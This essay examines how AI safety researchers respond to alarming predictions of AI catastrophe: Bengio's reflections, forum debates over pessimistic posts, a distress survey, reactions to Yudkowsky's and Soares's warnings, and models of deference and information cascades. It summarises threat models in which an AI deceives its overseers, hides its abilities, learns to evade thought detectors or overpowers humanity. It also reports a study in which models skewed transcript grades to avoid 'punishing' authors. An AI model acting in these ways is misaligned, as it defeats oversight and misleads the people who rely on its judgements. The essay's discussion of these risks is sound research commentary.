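In his August 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, recalls reading a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He understood Russell's argument that an AI's behaviour might not match human intentions, but did not take in what it meant for him emotionally. He continued to feel good about his research, "somehow looking the other way" when it came to catastrophe.

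Bengio explains that most people want to see themselves as good and their work as useful. It is painful to think that you may have contributed to something very destructive, so people brush the thought aside or look for reassuring arguments. In an interview for TIME's profile, he compared this to believing you had acted well all your life and then hearing that you had been building a bomb.

A gentler tone might not help with this barrier. Bengio was reading a book by Russell, a respected colleague, and its conclusion threatened his self-image. However calmly Russell put it, accepting that AI research might be leading to disaster would have meant Bengio questioning thirty years of his own work.

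But Bengio also had ordinary reasons for setting the risk aside. He thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away, the systems in his laboratory were too incompetent to seem threatening, and it was hard to design safety measures for machines nobody could yet describe. Someone with no pride at stake could have reached the same view, and Bengio changed his mind only when ChatGPT and GPT-4 proved far more capable than he had expected. His essay is good evidence that an eminent researcher felt an emotional barrier, but we can't tell from it how much the barrier lowered his estimate of the risk.

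### Should a pessimistic post offer something to do?

Debate on the EA Forum about alarm has largely been about its effect on people who already take AI risk seriously. In *A request to keep pessimistic AI posts actionable*, a user called tcelferact complained that titles such as "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky" were very tough emotionally and had led to less use of the forum. This is more or less the avoidance that Witte's model predicts. The user suggested that writers ask themselves what action they want readers to take. Yudkowsky's essay in *TIME* did well by this test because it called for specific policies, though it was harrowing. His 2022 post "Death with Dignity", which treated survival as very unlikely, was a harder case.

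One commenter replied that the forum's "epistemic climate" matters more than its emotional climate. In the commenter's view, writers should put accuracy before morale when they conflict, because knowing what is true is more central to the community than feeling motivated. tcelferact had already said that nobody should censor a realistic assessment, so the two disagreed less than it might seem.

Still, a strict rule that writers must pair bad news with a suggested action would mislead readers. Suppose ten researchers each test a safety method, and three find that theirs fails and have no replacement. If those three stay silent, readers see only the seven more hopeful results and become too optimistic. A writer who feels obliged to offer a remedy may also exaggerate how well it works. Writers can avoid both problems by stating the estimate plainly, then adding any action that seems worthwhile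 or admitting that none does.

A similar problem came up when another commenter proposed tags that would let overwhelmed readers hide pessimistic posts. tcelferact thought something was wrong with letting people filter out only the bad news about AI, and worried about missing important information.

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued in the same discussion that despair and resignation make people passive, while anger and moral outrage are more useful because they can unite people against a threat. He conceded that outrage also deepens divisions, can motivate violence and interferes with objective analysis. Outrage might therefore lead more people to act but make them worse at noticing when they are wrong.

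People don't always need strong emotion or a high estimate of the risk to act. Bengio's essay quotes the physicist Leo Szilard on a 1939 disagreement with Enrico Fermi about whether a nuclear chain reaction was possible. Fermi put the chance at about 10% and thought the conservative course was to play it down. Szilard thought that, even at those odds, it was to assume the reaction would happen and take every precaution.

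### Distress among people who work on AI safety

Many people who work on AI safety are struggling, according to a survey that Spencer Greenberg, founder of the psychology website Clearer Thinking, described on the *80,000 Hours* podcast in 2026. The median respondent reported six different psychological problems. Of those surveyed, 52% said that such problems had harmed their effectiveness at least moderately, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving.

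| Problem | Share reporting it |
|---|---|
| Difficulty switching off from work | 68% |
| Feeling like an impostor | 60% |
| Burnout | 59% |
| Guilt | 56% |
| Anxiety or worry | 54% |
| Loneliness or isolation | 32% |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% |
| Fear of death | 22% |

Few respondents seemed to have a clinical anxiety or depressive disorder. Chronic strain was more typical.

The most common complaints are familiar from other demanding jobs. If predictions of doom were the main cause, hopelessness and fear of death might be expected nearer the top of the list. Many people in the field also depend on short, highly competitive fellowships and grants. MATS, a research training programme, accepted about 15% of applicants around 2024 and only 4–7% more recently. But anxiety and guilt could well come from believing that the stakes are enormous, and someone who thinks the world may end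 within a few years has an obvious reason not to relax.

The survey can't separate these causes, because it had no comparison group doing similar work on a less frightening subject. People who are struggling may also be more likely to answer questions about struggling. Wise, Low and Darnell (2025), in *Positive effects of EA on mental health*, note that the wider effective altruism movement's surveys devoted to mental health were not meant to be representative. In a broader 2022 survey, they report, most respondents said that involvement in the movement was neutral or good for their mental health.

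Even if alarm were clearly linked to burnout, it would still be unclear how burnout affects belief. An exhausted researcher might become gloomier about everything, or might leave the field and stop thinking about the risk. No published study appears to have followed AI safety workers over time and recorded both their distress and their probability estimates.

### Motives for pessimism and for optimism

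*Consider chilling out in 2028*, a LessWrong post from mid-2025, goes further and suggests that distress may be a *cause* of pessimism. The post observes that the community around LessWrong has tried to frighten people into action for about two decades, and argues that nobody can stay in a state of emergency that long without exhaustion. It also speculates that some people express old emotional pain by describing the world as doomed and feel heard when others agree, and that each round of agreement makes the situation seem worse.

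The writer offers no data for this theory and admits that it would be hard to disprove. The writer also accepts that there is a real problem and "some sound logic" behind the warnings, but proposes that the community reconsider its focus on doom if things feel much the same in 2028. The first reply objected that most people with fairly short timelines expected the critical period around 2032 to 2037, so an uneventful 2028 would be weak evidence against them.

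Pessimists often say that they would love to be wrong. Violet Hour, another EA Forum user, points out that being wrong can mean two things. A researcher who predicts catastrophe would surely be relieved if it never came, but may be much less pleased to learn that the prediction was unreasonable from the start. That would suggest that their projects were less worthwhile, their community less effective and their own judgement worse than they had thought. Another point in the discussion was that some pessimists have a career and a reputation tied to the danger, so even a horrible belief can be convenient for them.

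Optimism can be just as convenient. Researchers who build more capable AI depend on that work continuing for their salaries and perhaps the value of their company shares. Bengio describes the role of pride, and hope matters too, since nobody wants to believe that their children will die young. He does not exempt himself or those who now agree with him from these biases, and writes that being certain of doom and mocking the risk as science fiction are both incompatible with an open mind.

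People on each side can find a motive on the other, so pointing one out seldom settles anything. A motive is a reason to check someone's argument more carefully, but it doesn't affect whether the argument is sound. If a researcher with a large shareholding in an AI company publishes an experiment showing that a model behaves safely, other researchers can repeat it, and their result won't depend on who owns the shares.

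Motives matter more when there is nothing to check except the person's word. In the earlier example, a colleague's alarm had a likelihood ratio of 2 and raised a reader's estimate that the danger was real from 5% to about 9.5%. Suppose the reader then learns that the colleague has professional, social and reputational reasons to be alarmed, and decides the colleague would be alarmed 90% of the time if the danger were real and 80% of the time if it were not. The likelihood ratio falls to 1.125, and the estimate should be only about 5.6%. The colleague's motives are a reason to give the alarm less weight, but not to lower the estimate below 5%.

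When Bengio warned about the dangers of AI in 2023, he was casting doubt on the value of his own career, so his warning was better evidence than one from someone who had built a career on those dangers.

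## How did alignment researchers receive the starkest predictions of doom?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has predicted AI catastrophe more bluntly than almost anyone. He published three especially stark warnings between April 2022 and September 2025, the last with Nate Soares, and alignment researchers answered each one publicly and at length. Most of these researchers already believed that AI could destroy humanity. They mainly disagreed with Yudkowsky about how certain the disaster was, and some objected to how he talked about it.

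### "Death with Dignity"

On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky announced on LessWrong that MIRI had a new strategy called "death with dignity". He thought it obvious that humanity would not solve alignment or even try very hard. He wrote that it is hard to stay motivated when doubling the chance of survival would only take it from "0% to 0%". He suggested that people stop pinning their hopes on survival and try to help humanity die with slightly more dignity.

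He measured dignity by humanity's log-odds of survival. If *p* is the probability of survival:

log-odds in bits = log₂ (p ÷ (1 − p))

A project that doubles the odds of survival adds one bit of dignity, whatever the odds were to start with.

| Chance of survival before | Odds before | Odds after one more bit | Chance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | 2 to 999 | 0.2% |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 2 to 9 | 18% |
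| 50% | 1 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 67% |

On this scale, a project that raises humanity's chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% is as good as one that raises it from 50% to 67%. Ten projects that each doubled the odds would multiply them by 1,024 and raise the chance from 0.1% to about 51%. Yudkowsky expected far less, perhaps a handful of projects that together added a few bits. Three bits, or three doublings of the odds, would raise the chance from 0.1% to only 0.8%.

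Measuring progress in log-odds of survival instead of probability mostly changes how the work feels. The two rise and fall together, so they favour the same plan for anyone who knows the starting chance. They can favour different plans for someone who thinks the starting chance might be either 0.1% or 50%, because one bit of log-odds, a doubling of the odds, adds almost nothing to a 0.1% chance but about 17 percentage points to a 50% chance. Yudkowsky recognised that effort matters most when the chance is near 50%. He wrote that he had fought hardest, and burned himself out to some degree, when survival seemed about that likely.

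He offered little evidence for putting the chance near zero. He asserted that MIRI had not solved alignment and that Christiano's proposals could not work. He also expected that Chris Olah's research on the inner workings of neural networks would at best produce a speculative warning, which managers would override. Much of the rest was advice, such as not lying to keep people's spirits up and not betting everything on a scheme that works only under a convenient assumption. The tone mixed grief and jokes.

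The ending made it hard to tell how much of this he meant. An imaginary reader asks whether the post is an April Fools' joke, and Yudkowsky answers "Why, of course!" before advising the reader to decide by working out what is true. Kraus calls the post "ostensibly" a joke. In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, the AI safety researcher Jeffrey Ladish thought most of it was serious, because he had heard Yudkowsky make the same claims at other times of the year. This uncertainty matters because anyone inclined to defer to Yudkowsky would first have to know what he believed.

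### Two names for one strategy

Many replies criticized the slogan without disputing the estimate. One commenter called it "tantamount to giving up" on an emotional level and predicted that it would push people towards "ineffective doomerism". Yudkowsky had tried to prevent this interpretation. When his imaginary reader asks whether dignity means accepting death, he answers that giving up would hardly increase the log-odds of survival. But Ladish searched for "dying with dignity" online and found pages about terminally ill patients ending their lives, so people who knew only the slogan could easily think it meant the opposite of what Yudkowsky intended.

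Ladish proposed "playing to your outs" instead. The phrase comes from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*, in which an "out" is a card or event that could still save a losing player. A good player who is far behind stops trying to limit the damage, identifies which unlikely draws would win, and plays as if one of them will come. For the sake of argument, Ladish accepted that humanity was probably doomed and that people should maximise the log-odds of survival. He considered his strategy identical to Yudkowsky's and changed only the mindset and name.

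This is close to a pure difference in framing, and readers responded to it. In the comments on *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, some worried that the new name would encourage recklessness. Card players know which cards are left in the deck, but nobody knows every way that humanity might survive. A person who believes they have found the only out may do something drastic and ruin other outs they had not noticed. Another commenter objected that if Yudkowsky was right, there were no outs. One defender of "dignity" argued that people can often tell which of two plans is more dignified even when neither seems to raise the chance of survival above 0%.

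Some anecdotal evidence suggests that Yudkowsky's pessimism demoralised people. Ladish spoke to a leading alignment researcher whose motivation "had taken a hit" because Yudkowsky constantly insisted that every plan would fail, though Ladish did not know how large the effect was. Other people reacted in the opposite way. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post decided to start working on alignment after concluding that the experts had no idea what to do, based on the post and a technical report from Christiano's research group whose strategy seemed unworkable. Fear-appeal theory allows for both reactions.

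### What "AGI Ruin" argued

Two months later, Yudkowsky (2022) set out his reasons in 43 numbered points in *AGI Ruin* (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence). He claimed that humanity, with the techniques it had, was not on course for even a decent chance of leaving any survivors. He would have settled for a powerful, useful AI with a less than 50% chance of killing over a billion people. He did not call alignment impossible, and thought people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future.

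The main argument in *AGI Ruin* runs roughly as follows:

1. **AI will not stop at human level.** AlphaZero, a game-playing program, overtook all human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself. A system far more intelligent than people could find a way to kill everyone, for example by ordering proteins online and persuading somebody to mix them into the first stage of a tiny factory.
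2. **Somebody will build such a system.** Within about two years of the first developer reaching a dangerous level, several others will reach it too. A weak, safe AI would not stop them. The first developer would have to use a powerful AI for a "pivotal act" that prevents everyone else from building a deadly one. Yudkowsky's example, which he said he did not actually advocate, was to destroy all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI.
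3. **Developers get only one chance.** They have to train the system while it is too weak to kill anyone and rely on its good behaviour lasting once it is strong enough. If it doesn't last, nobody will be alive to fix the mistake.
4. **Training does not reliably produce the intended goal.** Natural selection "trained" humans only to pass on their genes, but once they became intelligent they invented contraception. Yudkowsky concluded that an AI's abilities will carry over to new situations better than its alignment will.
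5. **Nobody can check.** Researchers cannot read a neural network's plans, and a capable AI could behave well in order to deceive them. If they train it to avoid thoughts that a detector flags, they also train it to have bad thoughts that the detector misses.

In the last few points of his list, Yudkowsky wrote that the field of AI safety was making no real progress and mostly attracted researchers who chose problems on which they could appear to succeed. He also took the fact that nobody else had written such a list as a sign that nobody else could. He called it a "poorly organized list of individual rants". It contained no new experiments and supported its claims with a few examples, such as Go and human evolution, and a great deal of reasoning.

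### Where Christiano agreed and disagreed

Two weeks later, Christiano (2022) replied to Yudkowsky in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, listing 19 agreements and 27 disagreements. He agreed that powerful AI systems had a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity, possibly in an abrupt coup and before experts agreed there was any danger. He also agreed that many alignment projects avoided the key difficulties. Christiano and Yudkowsky were therefore both far more worried than the typical machine-learning researcher in AI Impacts' surveys.

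Several of their disagreements were about evidence. Christiano accepted that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try, but he thought they could learn from earlier failures. Researchers can build small models that misbehave in the relevant ways and see which remedies work. In his view, the danger is that nothing forces companies to finish this research before they build a powerful system.

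Christiano also expected the danger to develop more gradually. He thought somewhat weaker AIs would transform research, including alignment work, before any AI could invent nanotechnology and use it to overpower humanity. Yudkowsky often imagined a system that hides its abilities while it waits to strike. Christiano replied that developers constantly train AI to do impressive things, so training would weed out any system that held back.

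Christiano thought animal breeding was a better comparison than evolution, because developers can choose which traits to reward. If someone had carefully bred humans for friendliness and willingness to accept correction, he would expect them to be friendly across the normal range of human behaviour, though their friendliness might break down at abilities far beyond that range. He also gave little weight to MIRI's failure to design an agent that would let people switch it off, because the world had spent very little effort on the problem and he thought MIRI would probably fail at most problems that established fields routinely solve.

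Other disagreements were about confidence. Yudkowsky was fairly sure that nobody could train powerful AI by having it imitate human thought. Christiano found this "fairly plausible", but thought the odds were closer to 50–50 given recent language models. He also wrote that he might have sympathised with Yudkowsky's pessimism about interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, if Yudkowsky had held it with moderate confidence.

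A little overconfidence at each step of a long argument can greatly inflate confidence in its conclusion. If a conclusion depends on five independent steps and each is 80% likely to be right, the chance that all five are right is 33%. But Yudkowsky presented several of his difficulties as sufficient on their own to defeat whole classes of proposals. If they really are separate obstacles, refuting one does little to help. Christiano answered that a reason for hope can also be sufficient on its own, because researchers need only one approach to succeed.

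Christiano also offered to compete with Yudkowsky at making predictions, on any questions Yudkowsky chose. If twenty years of thinking about AI had given Yudkowsky unusually good intuitions, Christiano reasoned, he should predict better than people without them. Christiano recalled two earlier forecasts that he thought Yudkowsky had got wrong: that physicists were mistaken about the Higgs boson, and that real AI would probably come from a small group instead of a large industry.

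Christiano thought that Yudkowsky had not engaged with the most serious proposals for alignment, had often made discussion difficult, and could not have described his opponents' views well enough to pass for one of them. These complaints about manner had little to do with fear, and a gentler author who argued the same way would have drawn most of the same criticism. In response to the claim that nobody else could have written Yudkowsky's list, Christiano pointed out that his own group's report described at least ten difficulties of the same type and severity, about half of which overlapped with Yudkowsky's.

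### How other researchers responded to the exchange

Several researchers sided with Christiano in the comments on *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. One had already written a private list of objections to "AGI Ruin" and found that it overlapped heavily with Christiano's. Yudkowsky asked, "Why privately?!" He wondered whether people had been afraid to disagree with him until Christiano did, and urged them to speak up, especially if they thought they had solutions. Readers who don't criticize a stark warning may therefore still disagree with it.

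Another researcher "updated down on alignment difficulty" after reading "AGI Ruin", because they had expected a gloomy post from Yudkowsky and were relieved that he had found no new kind of obstacle. This follows from Bayes' rule, since readers who already know an author is pessimistic learn nothing new from his tone, only from his reasons. If he lists all his reasons and readers have already answered each one, they should become less worried.

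The exchange did not settle the dispute. In *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*, alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy later described two lasting camps, which she called "Prosers" and "Poets". She counts Christiano and most industry safety teams among the Prosers, who expect to align AI that is roughly like today's.

### What the 2025 book claimed

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on 16 September 2025. They wrote it for people new to these debates, but alignment researchers reviewed it too. They argue, mostly along familiar lines, that AI developers can't reliably choose the goals of the systems they train, and that a superintelligent system would probably want something other than what people want, much as humans came to want things other than passing on their genes. They also argue that such a system would be able to defeat humanity,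 and they tell a story in which an AI does so. They compare present-day alignment research to alchemy and call for a worldwide halt, with restrictions that might cover clusters of as few as eight GPUs.

As in 2022, the evidence consists mainly of analogies and reasoning. The presentation is more accessible, though the book's title makes a flat prediction. Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible*, found the book "marginally less condescending" than the two men's earlier writing, but also less coherent, with premises that they did not fully explain.

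### Reviewers who were persuaded, wholly or in part

Zvi Mowshowitz's *Book Review* is among the most favourable reviews. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, specifies that the prediction is about a superintelligence built with roughly today's methods in a world much like today's, which the book's title leaves out. He would add "probably" before "dies" but otherwise agrees. He had already warned about AI for years, so his agreement does not show that the book changed his mind.

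Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in *I enjoyed most of IABIED* (2025). He thought the first two parts were the best available explanation of the basic danger for a general audience. He was sympathetic to something like a conditional version of the book's claim, but he had a "huge problem" with the way Yudkowsky and Soares moved between that version and the unconditional one in the book's title.

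Shlegeris argued that to justify the certainty of its title, the book would have to show that nothing likely to change before superintelligence arrives will make much difference. Superintelligence could be decades away, and by then researchers might have powerful AI to help them and much more experience of systems that do harmful things nobody intended. He thought these changes would offer many opportunities to reduce the risk, and the book says almost nothing about them. Shlegeris had argued for a similarly stark conclusion himself about five years earlier, before he began to change his mind about how quickly AI would take off.

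He would have supported the weaker thesis that nobody knows whether humanity will survive and that AI developers should have to show that the probability of extinction is extremely low. He still recommended the book to lay readers, but he was less keen on Yudkowsky and Soares as public representatives of AI safety, partly because they know little about experimental machine learning and "sometimes come across as blowhards to ML researchers". The remark about ML researchers was his impression of his colleagues, not the result of a survey.

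Aaron Scher, who had read or skimmed nearly every AI safety paper of 2024, found Shlegeris's review thoughtful but too demanding on one point. Shlegeris wanted the book to respond to the best plans for using AI to speed up alignment research, but he had admitted that most of those plans were unpublished. Scher considered the comparison with alchemy basically correct. He argued that people should worry when they hear a plan to get from alchemy to a successful first moon landing in about three years. A softer title would not have resolved this dispute, which was about how fast a science can mature.

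*Book review* (2025), on the Bayesian Investor blog, uses a rule from the writer Arthur C. Clarke to distinguish whether AI is dangerous from whether disaster is certain. Clarke wrote that a distinguished elderly scientist is almost certainly right when he calls something possible, but very probably wrong when he calls something impossible. The reviewer therefore recommends the first part of the book to anyone who is not at least mildly worried about AI, but thinks the book is overconfident in dismissing certain safety strategies.

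### Reviewers who were not persuaded

Will MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, puts the risk of an AI takeover at about 1–10%, depending on the definition. Rob Bensinger of MIRI answered his critical review in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the discussion of that reply, MacAskill says he had expected the strongest version of the case but found the arguments worse than he had anticipated. He writes mostly about certainty and its consequences, asking how anyone could be confident that all other safety work, even with help from advanced AI, will be so inadequate that only a global moratorium makes a meaningful difference.

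MacAskill feared that readers would decide that humanity was doomed and give up, or neglect easier ways to reduce the risk. He described a conversation with someone who took the danger of an AI takeover very seriously and could have doubled philanthropic spending on AI safety. This person assumed that "AI safety" meant stopping AI development, thought that would never happen, and was annoyed to hear about it. MacAskill guessed that Yudkowsky's essay in *TIME* was largely to blame. The story is about one person, who still believed in the danger and rejected only the proposed remedy.

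Bensinger had thought from MacAskill's review that MacAskill was fairly content with how AI companies were behaving. Shlegeris pointed out that MacAskill called the situation crazy and wanted governments to have the option of slowing AI down. Bensinger then concluded that MacAskill probably shared most of the views MIRI cared about. He wrote that those views mattered far more to MIRI than whether the risk was 20–50% or much higher. Shlegeris replied that Yudkowsky and Soares had chosen to build the book around the stronger claim, so reviewers could reasonably respond to it. In this case, the certainty of the book's message drew attention to the two sides' biggest disagreement and away from policies both might have supported.

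Changing Lanes' *Book Review*, by contrast, mainly objected that the book never establishes one specific premise, that a capable AI must come to want things. When the blogger reposted the review, he conceded that a new report from Anthropic suggested this might be starting to happen. Models had to grade transcripts and learned that a negative grade would lead to "punishment" for the transcript's author. They gave positive grades about 74% of the time. When the instructions said that *positive* grades would lead to punishment, the figure fell to 3%. The result is only suggestive, because the models may have learned from human writing that people avoid getting others punished. Still, it moved the blogger towards a premise that the book had not convinced him of.

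### Did the starkness help?

Yudkowsky's warnings attracted attention; "Death with Dignity" alone received 546 comments. One EA Forum user shared Christiano's reply to "AGI Ruin" and agreed with it more than with anything else on the subject. The user admitted that the reply lacked the original's rhetorical force, and regretted that the most attention-grabbing piece did not seem to be the most accurate. But Yudkowsky was already the best-known writer on LessWrong, so his warnings might have attracted attention even if he had worded them plainly.

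Both sides of the argument about tone think their honest message is also the better publicity, though neither would change it for that reason. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* observes that incrementalists think moderation keeps them on good terms with universities, companies and governments, while MIRI thinks the public is tired of carefully tested phrases and ready for a clear case. Both may be right, because a style that wins over the public could still put off machine-learning researchers.

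The evidence that stark predictions lower trust is mostly second-hand. Besides the potential donor and Shlegeris's remark about blowhards, one commenter on "Death with Dignity" described a brother who dismissed AI risk because he saw Yudkowsky as an alarmist with a cult-like following. But the brother's main examples were old controversies on LessWrong, not the wording of a warning. Another commenter argued that far fewer people would have been convinced of the problem without Yudkowsky. Among alignment researchers, the more common complaint was that he was more confident than his arguments justified. Christiano credited him with many good points but wrote that he "makes confident assertions that are much stronger than anything suggested by actual argument".

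Whether the researchers agreed seems to have depended more on the arguments than on the tone. Christiano accepted some of Yudkowsky's claims and rejected others, although Yudkowsky had made them all in much the same style. Shlegeris did the same with the book. If alarm had simply repelled either of them, he would have had little reason to accept so much of the case for danger. But their judgements matched opinions they had held for years, so their replies do not show that the arguments changed anyone's mind.

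Upvotes, sales and reviews measure attention or approval, not whether readers changed their estimates of the risk. When a reader of "Death with Dignity" asked why so many people had upvoted it, one person answered that candid discussion was valuable and another that the post gave useful advice. Someone could upvote it for either reason without becoming more worried. Shlegeris's review had a score of 189 on LessWrong about a day after he posted it, but it both recommends the book and rejects its thesis, so the votes could be for either opinion. Sales of the book would include copies bought by its critics and copies that nobody read.

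The poll at the Harvard event about the book measured estimates before and after, but few respondents were researchers. Among the alignment researchers who discussed these three warnings, the one who most clearly reported a change of view after reading them became more optimistic.

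## How do beliefs about AI risk spread from one researcher to another?

Few researchers have time to check every argument about AI risk themselves, so they also consider what their colleagues believe, which is often sensible. But if many people get their views from the same few sources, a belief can look much better supported than it is, and a community can settle on a mistake even though each member is reasoning well.

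### When is it reasonable to defer?

Deference means adopting a view because others hold it, without checking their reasons. Philosophers sometimes use the word for adopting another person's exact probability, while people in the alignment community usually mean moving partway towards it. Deferring to an alarmed colleague can make a researcher less worried, for example if the researcher puts the risk at 60% and the colleague puts it at 40%.

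In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel (2022) considers it natural and rational for people new to a subject to defer to others. If he had ten hours to form a view on some use of nanotechnology, he would not spend them learning the chemistry while ignoring everyone who had already studied the question.

Garfinkel wrote his post because he thought people gave Yudkowsky's estimates too much weight. Yudkowsky's "Death with Dignity" had set off a big reaction without offering substantial new arguments, and Garfinkel couldn't imagine a similar post by someone else having nearly as much impact. He inferred that Yudkowsky's beliefs, and not only his arguments, influence people. This is plausible, though many of the replies to Yudkowsky were critical.

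Garfinkel thinks Yudkowsky's estimates deserve no more weight than those of other established alignment researchers. The first person to develop an idea has probably thought about it longest, but may also be attached to it, or may have got there first by drawing conclusions the evidence didn't yet support. Garfinkel listed early predictions by Yudkowsky that he considered dramatic and overconfident, including one Yudkowsky made when he was young, that nanotechnology would probably kill everyone within a decade. Garfinkel admitted he had cherry-picked the examples.

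A critic replied that people who break new ground will inevitably have a mixed record, and that deference mainly helps people decide which ideas to take seriously, not which probability to adopt. Garfinkel answered that the community already took AI risk seriously and now needed to know whether the risk was 5% or 99%. These positions are compatible, because people can defer to original thinkers about which dangers to investigate and to good forecasters about how likely those dangers are. However, nobody has a track record of forecasting human extinction.

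### Counting one source many times

In the earlier example, a colleague's alarm had a likelihood ratio of 2 and raised a reader's estimate from 5% to about 9.5%. Five such colleagues who had reached their views independently would raise it to about 63%. If all five had taken their view from the same report, the reader should treat them as one source and stay near 9.5%.

Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, suspected that people in the alignment community treated one another's timeline forecasts as independent when all of them came from "the same (e.g.) ten people". This would make them too confident, and groups who talked to each other most would converge without good reason. He suggested that people say where their forecasts come from, even if that means admitting they don't know whom to trust.

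In the comments on Clarke's post, one person recalled hearing from over a dozen people in 2018 that AI would soon reach some new level of ability. When asked why, they said that smart people they trusted had told them. The commenter spoke to a couple of those trusted people, who had heard it from other smart people and from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Hassabis turned out to be right about a year later. Deferring to others had led these people to a true belief, but their agreement added little evidence beyond Hassabis's own opinion.

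Asking for reasons doesn't fully solve the problem. Another commenter warned that listeners may think they are judging a technical argument when they are really trusting the person who gives it. That person may also have left out the counterarguments, or never heard them.

Clarke then surveyed users of the EA Forum and LessWrong, and 91 of them named the people they deferred to most on timelines. They most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, each at least twice as often as anyone else. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, Christiano, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky came next. The write-up also counted Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky as a single cluster because their views were so closely related.

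A handful of people had unusual influence, though many respondents said they relied on their own judgement. This second finding is less certain because respondents were volunteers, the community admires independent thinking, and people can't easily tell where their own views come from. One person who discussed the results admitted that even opinions that felt like their own were heavily influenced by hearing that Cotra said 2040 or 2050 and Kokotajlo said five or seven years. The survey also predates ChatGPT and covered only timelines, so it doesn't show whom people follow on the probability of catastrophe.

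### How a sensible group can settle on the wrong answer

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, showed mathematically how copying can lead a whole group to the wrong choice. In their model, people choose one after another whether to adopt something, such as a new crop. The model applies equally well to researchers who announce in turn whether they think a warning is sound.

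Suppose the warning is equally likely to be sound or unsound. Each researcher has one private piece of evidence, called a *signal*, which is correct 70% of the time. Researchers can see everyone's earlier verdicts but not the signals behind them.

1. **The first researcher** follows their own signal.
2. **The second researcher** can work out the first one's signal from the verdict. If their own signal agrees, they give the same verdict. If it disagrees, the two signals cancel out and the second researcher tosses a coin.
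3. **The third researcher** sees either two different verdicts, which cancel out, or two matching ones. After different verdicts, the third researcher is in the same position as the first. After matching verdicts, they join the other two *whatever their own signal says*.

To see why, start with the chances of each outcome after two researchers:

- Both are right: 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 × ½ = 0.595
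- Both are wrong: 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 × ½ = 0.195
- They disagree: 0.7 × 0.3 × ½ + 0.3 × 0.7 × ½ = 0.21

The halves come from the coin tosses. Two matching verdicts are 0.595 ÷ 0.195, or about 3.05, times as likely to be right as wrong. A third researcher whose own signal points the other way multiplies this by 3/7. The result is odds of about 1.3 to 1, or a 57% chance that the first two are right, so it makes sense for the third to agree with them.

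The fourth researcher knows that the third would have agreed with the first two in any case, so the third verdict adds no information. The fourth therefore faces the same choice as the third and also agrees, as does everyone afterwards, in what is called an information cascade.

If the first two researchers disagree, the next two start afresh with the same chances. The share of cascades that are wrong is therefore:

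0.195 ÷ (0.595 + 0.195) ≈ 24.7%

About one cascade in four leads everyone to the wrong answer. A researcher who ignored everybody else would be wrong 30% of the time, so watching a long line of colleagues hardly helps. If people could see nine signals and went with the majority, they would be wrong only about 10% of the time. With more signals, the error rate would shrink towards zero. Cascades also start quickly. The chance that none has begun after ten researchers is 0.21⁵, or about 1 in 2,400.

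An information cascade is fragile because a thousand matching verdicts contain no more evidence than the two that started it. If a public finding as reliable as one person's evidence contradicts the shared verdict, the next researcher has reason to use their own evidence again.

The model also implies that a group can be wrong more often when an eminent, slightly better-informed researcher speaks first. Suppose the first person's signal is right 71% of the time and everyone else's 70%. The second person no longer flips a coin when their own signal conflicts with the first verdict, because the first person's evidence is slightly better. Everyone therefore copies the first verdict, and the group is wrong 29% of the time instead of 24.7%. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, mention an old remedy from the Sanhedrin, the high court of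 ancient Israel, where judges voted in reverse order of seniority.

### What changes when people can explain themselves

Unlike people in the basic model, researchers can give a probability instead of a yes or no, explain their reasons, and change their minds later. A colleague whose estimate moves from 20% to 15% after running an experiment reveals some private evidence, even if both numbers would count as "worried". According to Bikhchandani and colleagues' 2021 review, a wide range of possible answers generally makes wrong cascades less harmful, and seeing everyone's evidence eventually leads a group to the truth.

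But if asking for reasons takes even a little time, wrong cascades can survive, according to the review, because at some point it becomes easier to copy the last person than to find out why they believe what they do. Stated probabilities don't help much either if listeners treat each one as independent, which economists call *correlation neglect*. In some models it makes people almost certain of something false, and their certainty grows as more people join in, so the consensus is much harder to break than an ordinary cascade.

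New public evidence can correct a cascade of mistaken beliefs, and a steady supply of it eventually will. This is more likely to help with beliefs about timelines than with beliefs about extinction. Researchers who copied a forecast of slow progress find out within a few years that it was wrong, whereas decisive evidence that AI can kill everyone might arrive too late to use.

Nobody has shown that beliefs about AI risk come from a cascade. Researchers' estimates of the risk range from near zero to near certainty, which a single cascade across the whole field would not easily explain. Separate cascades within circles of friends and colleagues would explain that range better, but so would honest disagreement about the arguments.

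### How independent are the voices in AI safety?

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes a community in which recruitment and research reinforce each other. Ahmed and colleagues imagine a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads the book *Superintelligence*, follows debates on web forums and decides to work on AI risk. The student then takes a job building language models and spends evenings reading safety papers on the same forums. The student could come across the same idea at university, in a career guide and in a research paper without realising that all three came from one network.

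The study describes the community's practices but does not measure how far members' estimates moved, or whether they moved in the wrong direction. It drew little response on LessWrong, where one reader of the abstract and introduction complained that they had trouble finding the main point.

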